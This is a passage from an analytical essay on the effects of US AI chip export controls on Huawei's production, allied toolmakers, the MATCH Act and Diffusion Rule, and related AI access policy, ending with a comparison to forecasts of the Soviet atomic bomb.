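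The arithmetic is easy to check using total processing performance, the measure in the American rules. McGuire's high case has a million Ascend 910Cs, at about 12,600 each, and a million Ascend 950s, at 8,000. Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips, 80% of them from the Blackwell generation and 20% from the newer Rubin. Epoch AI's specifications imply about 54,000 for a late Blackwell chip and 140,000 for a Rubin, or 71,200 on average. Huawei's share is then

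(1 million × 12,600 + 1 million × 8,000) / (6.75 million × 71,200) = 4.3%

In 2027, 4 million Ascend 950s would have 2.3% of the computing power of 10.1 million Rubins. Huawei's faster schedule could raise this share. If half of its 2027 chips were Ascend 960s with twice the performance, the share would be 3.4%, provided enough memory was available for them.

The production forecasts vary much more than the chip specifications do.

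| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire said his high estimate for 2025 was double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. His median case therefore looks too low for 2025, and probably for 2026 too.

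Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 looks low because they counted only chips with Chinese HBM, considering slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use slower memory in about 750,000 of its 2026 chips, half the total. It expects another 510,000 to use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 to use HBM made in China. The controls on memory have hurt Huawei, but it has found a way around them by using slower memory.

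In September 2026, Epoch AI used its own estimates of memory supply to put Huawei's computing power at just under 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper limit of 6%. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI thinks the figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

Forecasts that sound far more favourable to China usually measure Chinese companies' share of the Chinese market. Bernstein Research expects them to supply 55% of the AI chips China buys in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028 (Forkast). Morgan Stanley expects them to supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded that $67 billion in one quarter of 2026, so Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly all of their home market and still produce a small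 fraction of the world's AI computing power.

All of these comparisons leave out other companies, and adding them would probably favour the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year.

### Before and after the controls

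China was trying to build a chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. Its main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and SemiAnalysis dates the memory chipmaker CXMT to 2016. The controls therefore don't deserve credit for everything these programmes have produced since.

The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, 69% more than the second round, which had raised 47% more than the first. The controls may have caused some of the acceleration, but an ambitious government might have spent more anyway. The years before 2022 also don't show how spending would have grown without controls, because the United States had been restricting Huawei since 2019.

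Huawei's spending is better evidence that the controls stimulated investment. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent almost nothing on chipmaking tools in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SMIC, which had been making chips for two decades, spent about as much that year on all its capital investment. A phone and telecoms company would probably not have built its own chip factories if it could still have ordered from TSMC.

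Huawei came closest to matching Nvidia's chips when it used foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, the best Western AI chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast by the time of Huawei's Ascend 910C. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and Huawei had obtained nearly 3 million pieces of TSMC silicon in violation of the controls. The gap has since widened to about sevenfold with the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI expects it to exceed seventeenfold in 2027. These comparisons use different number formats, so the reversal is probably less sharp than it looks.

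Epoch AI also expects that SMIC won't get beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. Huawei was buying 5-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2020. If the forecast is right, the controls will have set Huawei back about ten years in manufacturing technology, even though they turned it into a chip manufacturer.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if there had been enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every processor from China's advanced factories. Epoch AI estimates actual production that year at less than a third of that, with inferior memory in half of the chips. The gap probably understates the total effect of the controls, since without them SMIC would also have had better machines. But the 5 million figure depends on Huawei finding enough customers while competing freely with Nvidia, which is doubtful.

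### What economists have found

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. It found that these suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Together the suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

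So the controls did hurt American companies, at least for a while. But the study covers many kinds of supplier, and Nvidia, for one, has not run short of money for research.

Han, Jiang and Mei, in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. Greater separation in a field was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and stock-market value for Chinese firms. This correlation covers many technologies over two decades, so it can't isolate the effect of the chip controls. It fits what has happened in chips, though, where Chinese companies have invented a good deal to work around the lack of parts they would rather have bought.

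Patents are a poor measure of catching up. Huawei needed ingenuity to make a useful AI chip without HBM, and would probably get patents for it. With HBM, it would have made better chips without needing those inventions.

### Training on Chinese chips

Developers have trained large models on Ascend chips. Huawei's own researchers reported in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascends. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 10^25 operations. Anthropic gave an upper limit ten times higher, 10^26, for most of its 2026 models.

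According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers had judged the Ascend 910C to be about 60% as good as an Nvidia H100, but a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

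Running a finished model is easier than training one. DeepSeek's V4 worked on both Nvidia and Huawei chips at release, Wccftech reports. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware prove that the country's chip industry is competitive. These models show that Chinese chips are useful, but a model that runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips may have been trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

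The controls could help Huawei most with software. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to find and fix faults in CANN, the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and the fixes benefit everyone who uses Ascends. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest. Skilled and motivated people can fix bad software without imports, unlike a shortage of lithography machines.

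### Replacing a product and keeping pace

China is doing well at replacing imported AI chips with domestic ones that do the same job. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. The controls have very likely sped up this shift, and so have Chinese officials by discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

Huawei has a harder time keeping pace because Nvidia's products keep improving. Huawei expects its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to the peak performance of the Nvidia B200, which arrived in late 2024. Even if Huawei meets every date on its published schedule, it could remain about four years behind Nvidia.

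Huawei's output of AI computing power could also grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If Nvidia grows at that rate and Huawei doubles its output every year, Huawei's output would go from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 2.6% in 2028. To match Nvidia by 2030, Huawei would have to multiply its output by more than five every year for four years.

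Such growth is unlikely while China lacks HBM and EUV machines. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese memory makers have 18 times as much HBM capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

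## What allies and other countries do

Huawei's chip programme most lacks EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from Dutch and South Korean companies. The American government can forbid its own companies to sell to China, but to keep these products out, it has to persuade other governments or compel their companies.

Suppose a Chinese factory wants 100 etching machines and would normally buy half from an American company and half from a Japanese one. If only the United States bans sales, and the Japanese company can make 40 of the 50 missing machines, the factory still gets 90. The American company loses 50 sales and the Japanese company gains 40. If Japan joins the ban, the factory can get only machines made in China. An American ban alone therefore greatly reduces American companies' sales but has little effect on China's supply, and Japanese companies sell the most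 when Japan doesn't join.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so the Dutch government can block their sale to China by refusing export licences. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so American officials can claim authority over them under the foreign direct product rule. That could lead foreign companies to stop using American parts, as European satellite makers once did.

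### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when, under American pressure, it declined to renew ASML's export licence. The October 2022 rules then stopped the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's most advanced factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still do so. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023, and Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

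The Dutch and Japanese rules left gaps. ASML's older immersion machines did not need a Dutch export licence until September 2024, although factories can use them to make 7-nanometre chips. Both countries also mostly restrict types of machine, while the United States restricts sales to particular factories as well. A Chinese factory on an American list could therefore still buy tools from Tokyo Electron that Japan did not restrict.

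China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. The House select committee on China found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the world's five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Three of those five companies are American, so the increase does not by itself show that allies took American business. Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment, and most of what they bought was legal under every country's rules.

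South Korea has mostly relied on its companies to follow American rules instead of writing matching ones. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it applied the foreign direct product rule to Samsung and SK Hynix. The same package exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers because their governments had their own controls.

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also own large chip factories in China that need American tools. In 2022 BIS let them keep importing equipment, and it later gave them open-ended permission. In 2025 it replaced that permission with one-year approvals. The plants can keep running, but the need for yearly renewal gives American officials leverage over Korean and Taiwanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

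### Who may repair the machines

American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap, because toolmakers keep full-time staff inside the factories to calibrate the machines and replace parts. Some experts told the newsletter that the tools would be useless within a year without this servicing.

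That seems too optimistic about a servicing ban. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors, so they could do the same work for someone else if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to cope fairly well with etching and deposition tools, where Chinese products are close to good enough, and much less well with lithography.

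### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would close these gaps with or without the allies' consent. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its sponsors, complained that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last" (statement from Rep. Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

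The version prepared for a House committee vote that month, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works like this:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the "chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories that matter most. They have to consider whether China already makes a comparable machine in large numbers, since withholding a tool achieves little if the buyer has a substitute.
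2. American diplomats ask the allies to restrict those tools, to presume denial for anything going to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, or up to 300 if an ally is making real progress, the Commerce Department extends American controls to the products of any ally that hasn't complied. It can claim authority over a machine with any American content at all.
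4. If the ally later adopts equivalent rules, the department can lift the American ones. The whole law expires after five years.

News reports usually give the deadline as 150 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, takes that figure from the bill's Senate sponsors.

The House text also forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A Dutch official might understandably conclude from that clause that the bill is partly about market share.

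The Dutch government objects mainly to the principle. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). If the bill passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask the American government not to enforce it (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers four days later, where the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua (2026), *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

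Export controls also threaten allied companies' sales. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, although IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the share at about a fifth. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese toolmakers develop faster, but they are already taking business from foreign suppliers. Five large Japanese toolmakers' sales in China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, which Wang's *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (2026) links to China's effort to build its own equipment industry. If allied companies will lose these customers anyway, a ban costs them less than their current sales suggest.

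On 8 December, IO+ reported that Congress might delay the bill until 2027. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes McGuire as saying that the new version is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today. The House had not yet voted, and Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

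ChinaTalk compares the bill with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to carry on, and Reagan backed down within months. ChinaTalk expects the allies to react less strongly this time, partly because American officials have spent years negotiating first. It also argues that tool sales matter to a few companies, whereas the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security. But ASML is one of Europe's most valuable companies and a large part of the Dutch economy, so this second reason is weaker than ChinaTalk suggests. A better reason to expect compliance is that ASML can't easily build its machines without American parts, whatever the Dutch government tells it to do.

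### The Diffusion Rule

The MATCH Act covers the few countries that make chipmaking tools. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits on AI chips for almost every country. It was meant to stop chips from being diverted to China and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and closely allied countries.

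| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A national cap for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

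The basic cap was 790 million units of total processing performance over three years, or about 50,000 H200s at 15,800 units each. That is slightly more than a three-month training run of 10^26 operations needs. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the American government. Approved American cloud companies could build beyond the cap, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

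The European Commission objected at once because the rule split the EU's single market, putting ten members in the top group and 17 in the middle group. Polish ministers protested that their country, a loyal NATO member, was in the middle group. Microsoft, which had helped design some of the safeguards for exports to the Gulf, warned that customers in the middle group would turn to China.

In 2025 that warning was mostly about the future, because Huawei had few chips to export. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Those chips, at about 12,600 units of computing power each, would have matched fewer than 2,400 H200s. But a government that plans its data centres ten years ahead has to consider what Huawei might sell in 2030, and a cap gives it a reason to make sure it can still buy from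 Huawei then.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It said the caps would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

### Selling complete systems

The replacement policy is to sell more instead of rationing. An executive order in July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign governments. The reasoning resembles Huang's case for selling to China, but it is stronger when the buyer is a friendly country with no chip industry to protect.

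The Gulf states were the first big customers. In May 2025 President Trump and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's new state-backed company, Humain, ordered its first Nvidia chips. That November the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 54,000 units per chip, each company's allowance came to 1.9 billion units, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed its whole country over three years.

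Supporters of these deals point out that the Gulf has cheap energy and money to spend, and that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment to get access to American technology. Critics worry about diversion and about placing so much computing power under governments that also trade heavily with China. American companies will run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, which reduces the risk of diversion but does less to address the concern about government control, since the buildings and power supply would remain in Abu Dhabi if relations soured.

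Allied companies compete for these sales and for those that controls prevent American companies from making. When China barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure in 2023, American officials reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. This was the etching-machine problem in reverse, because China had refused an American product and would suffer almost no harm if Korean companies supplied replacements.

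### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc reported. The order applied equally to citizens of Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to The News International. Customers apparently didn't get Fable 5 back until about the start of July.

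The legal basis was a control category that the Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced models, according to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*. So the administration used part of a rule it had promised not to enforce, and used it against countries the rule had favoured.

Euronews (2026) collected reactions from European politicians, many of whom called for more investment in European AI. IAPP considers the episode a dispute about AI safety that officials handled with the wrong tool, not a kill switch aimed at Europe, and notes that Americans lost access too. Fortune (2026) suggests that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have had more to do with the order than foreign users did. Both explanations are plausible, but either would leave European hospitals and banks dependent on American domestic politics. A dispute between an American company and its own government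 could cut off a service in France even when France has good relations with Washington.

### National programmes and how far their models trail

Allied governments were already paying for their own AI before the shutdown. They feared losing access to American systems, and they feared their industries would fall behind if they bought all their AI from abroad.

The European Union has planned about €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would hold about 7% as many chips as McGuire expected Nvidia to make in 2026. ASML became the largest shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer, when it invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. Japan is subsidising both a new chipmaker, Rapidus, and domestic AI models. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model, aiming for 95% of the performance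 of the world's best. It also arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi funds research institutes that publish the Falcon and K2 models.

These programmes can protect a country from losing access to Claude or GPT, but almost all of them run on American chips, so they can't protect it from a change in chip export rules.

There are few careful measurements of how far allied models trail the American frontier. Mistral, LG and the Emirati institutes publish the weights of many of their best models. In early 2026 these were weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models, which were themselves about six months behind the frontier. LG's K-EXAONE was one of the stronger allied models, ranking seventh among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. Most of the others probably lag the frontier by a year or more.

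The claim that countries will catch up regardless of export controls seems weak as a general rule. Germany, Japan and Britain had skilled researchers, full access to American models and no American chip ban, but their developers still fell further behind than China's. Controls can't explain this difference. China has spent more, and it has a larger home market and more companies competing to build frontier models.

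### Do Chinese open-weight models change the choice?

A government that has downloaded Kimi or Qwen can keep using it whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide. It can also run the model on its own servers, so the developer can't see its data. For a country that wants protection against a repeat of June 2026, downloading a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

Several national programmes, including Singapore's, have already used Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on one of them. In South Korea, the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the national model contest in January 2026 because part of its entry came from Qwen. Korean officials wanted the country to be able to build a model itself. That is a reasonable goal if Chinese companies might stop publishing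 their best work, as Anthropic believes they are starting to do.

A Chinese model may be good enough for ordinary office work, which weakens an American threat to withhold models. The threat still matters for the most difficult uses. A bank that wants to find its own software flaws before an attacker does would want the best model available, and the British and American tests found that Kimi K3 was far behind in that skill.

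Chinese models also give allies bargaining power, because American officials who want other countries to buy American AI have to compete with models that are free to download. According to Chow, American officials were debating in July how tightly to control access to the best American models and how to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. The June shutdown helped control access but hurt adoption abroad.

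### Chinese retaliation

China can also harm countries that cooperate with the United States by restricting its own exports. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch announced their DUV controls, China introduced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. Some European car-parts factories had to stop production for lack of magnets, although Europe had no part in the dispute.

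In October 2025 China went further with its own version of the foreign direct product rule, claiming authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with the United States, but ASML and its customers had learned that two governments could claim control over the same machine.

That autumn, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move the company's technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car factories ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order after seven weeks. China was able to hurt European industry by withholding chips that cost a few cents and are nowhere near the frontier.

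It is harder to show that retaliation has changed allies' export controls. The best evidence is from Japan. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan still allows servicing, but protecting Tokyo Electron's profits is reason enough for that, so the threats may have made little difference.

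China has since punished Japan over a separate dispute. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might use force if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, citing Japan's "re-militarization" (China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026)). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chemical used to make chips, citing dumping (Chan and Yamaguchi's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026)).

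These measures hurt Japanese companies, but they may also weaken the earlier threat. Japan had an incentive to hold back on chip controls as long as doing so protected its supplies. If China cuts those supplies over Taiwan anyway, Japan has less to lose by agreeing to what the United States wants on servicing.

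## The atomic bomb: forecasts of catch-up and the policies built on them

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials, generals and scientists forecast how long this monopoly would last and used their forecasts to argue for very different policies. Many of their memoranda are now public, so anyone can compare what they expected with what happened.

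### The forecasts

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made the most accurate early forecast. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote it five weeks before the first atomic test. They estimated that after an American demonstration, other countries might take three or four years to overcome the head start and eight or ten to draw even. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

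The table compares this with other forecasts. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes the proposal in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made theirs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave his longest estimate to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). Most of the others come from works by two historians, Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

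| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3 or 4 years | 1947 to 1948 |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 or 4 years after a demonstration | 1948 to 1949 |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years without outside help | 1960 to 1965 |
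| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| October 1946 | American intelligence analysts | A range of dates | 1950 to 1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | A single date | January 1951 |
| July 1948 and August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest | Mid-1953 most likely |

Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb slightly too soon, but almost everyone who made a forecast after the war expected it too late. The US Air Force was an exception, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), but it may have been right out of self-interest. Gordin points out that the Air Force would carry the bombs and so stood to gain from an early Soviet threat, while the Navy stood to gain from a late one.

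The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as its analysts did more work. In 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they considered mid-1950 only "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Gordin found a similar drift among people who said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949.

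He also blames vagueness about what it meant to have a bomb. It could mean knowing how to build one, testing one, or having enough to fight a war. Franck and colleagues avoided some of this vagueness by forecasting two dates, but they were right about only one. At the end of 1949 the United States had about 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had almost none. The Soviet stockpile did not surpass the American one until the late 1970s.

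### Why Groves was so far out

Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than anyone else who made a forecast. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. They knew how much industry the bomb had required, and they thought the Soviet economy could not provide it.

According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, Groves consulted the companies that had built his plants. A DuPont official told him in May 1945 that Soviet engineers would not live long enough to copy the plutonium works at Hanford, even with the blueprints. DuPont's president estimated that they would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant if they had the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive thought that a gas diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would take them at least ten years.

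But the Soviet Union needed only one route to a bomb, and its plutonium reactor was running by June 1948 while its diffusion plant fell behind. The difficulty of gas diffusion therefore hardly affected the date of the first test, and DuPont's president had been about right. In 1948 Groves was still telling the public that the Soviet Union would need a decade even if it had the complete American blueprints.

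Groves also expected a shortage of uranium to hold back the Soviet Union. In December 1945 he reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the uranium output of countries already producing it (Groves, 1945). This figure left out undeveloped deposits. Franck and colleagues had already argued that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had large deposits. It did find usable ore, although Steury notes that some of it contained only 1% or 2% uranium.

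American intelligence had good evidence that the shortage was ending. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use on this scale except making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. The CIA's analysts concluded that the Soviet programme could not be that large, because the country did not have enough ore. A March 1948 report also assumed that Western restrictions on exporting nuclear equipment were working.

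The ore shortage was real, and Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay in the Soviet programme. But the analysts wrongly treated their estimate of the ore supply as more certain than evidence of what Soviet factories were doing with the ore.

### Talks or monopoly

People who expected a Soviet bomb soon tended to want early talks. Bush and Conant proposed an international body that would share scientific information freely and inspect every nuclear laboratory and plant in the world. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also urged openness because he was convinced that the Soviet Union would do all it could to catch up, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944 (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). Groves expected the monopoly to last 20 years and to give the United States a military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July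 1945, hoped it would make the Soviet government easier to deal with.

On 25 April 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told President Truman that no other country could build the bomb for some years, but that the American monopoly could not last indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). In July Stimson wanted to explore trading a share in the discovery for political reform in the Soviet Union, but by September he had decided that this would only cause resentment.

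Stimson now proposed approaching the Soviet government directly and offering that the United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he argued that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered far less than whether it was a willing partner by then. He thought that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviet Union distrustful and spur it to greater efforts. He accepted that his plan might let it build a bomb a little sooner.

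Stimson therefore thought the Soviet effort to catch up would depend partly on American behaviour. Unknown to him, Stalin had already ordered an all-out programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. A friendly approach in September would have come too late to prevent that order, though it might have affected how many bombs the Soviet Union later built.

Experts had told Stimson that catching up would take four to twenty years. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, argued that even a twenty-year lead would end, so the United States should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead. This made the case for talks less dependent on a date. It seems the best use anyone made of the forecasts, because it did not require choosing between Groves's estimate and the physicists'.

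Truman never fully committed to Stimson's plan. About 70% of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*. On 8 October Truman told reporters that other countries could not use the know-how anyway, and that if they caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook, just as we did", according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1945). Byrnes had already tried to use the American monopoly as leverage at a conference in London. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and Byrnes came home with almost nothing.

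The American government proposed international control in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a tougher version, in which no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

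When a lead is temporary, the leader has reason to negotiate early and the follower has reason to wait. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. If it waited a few years, it could negotiate with a bomb of its own.

### Why the Soviet Union was quick

Gordin thinks the forecasters' biggest omission was Stalin. Groves assumed that the ruined Soviet economy would also have to meet ordinary needs. But Stalin could take food, labour and materials from a poor population, and remove whole factories from Eastern Europe, without answering to voters.

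Soviet scientists also had a great deal of help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy of it. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that showed which approaches had worked. Groves had testified that with the knowledge gained he could build a bomb from nothing in about two years instead of almost three, so avoiding dead ends alone saved a lot of time.

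The Soviet army found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reportedly thought this had saved a year. German specialists also helped. One group, under Nikolaus Riehl, produced uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the Bitterfeld calcium was going.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that the country would otherwise have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952. In 1951 a congressional committee put the saving at 18 months or more. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in September 1951, which fits these estimates. But if the supply of uranium limited the program's speed, as Gordin's account suggests, the saving could have been smaller, because a bomb design would not have been much use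 until there was plutonium to put in it.

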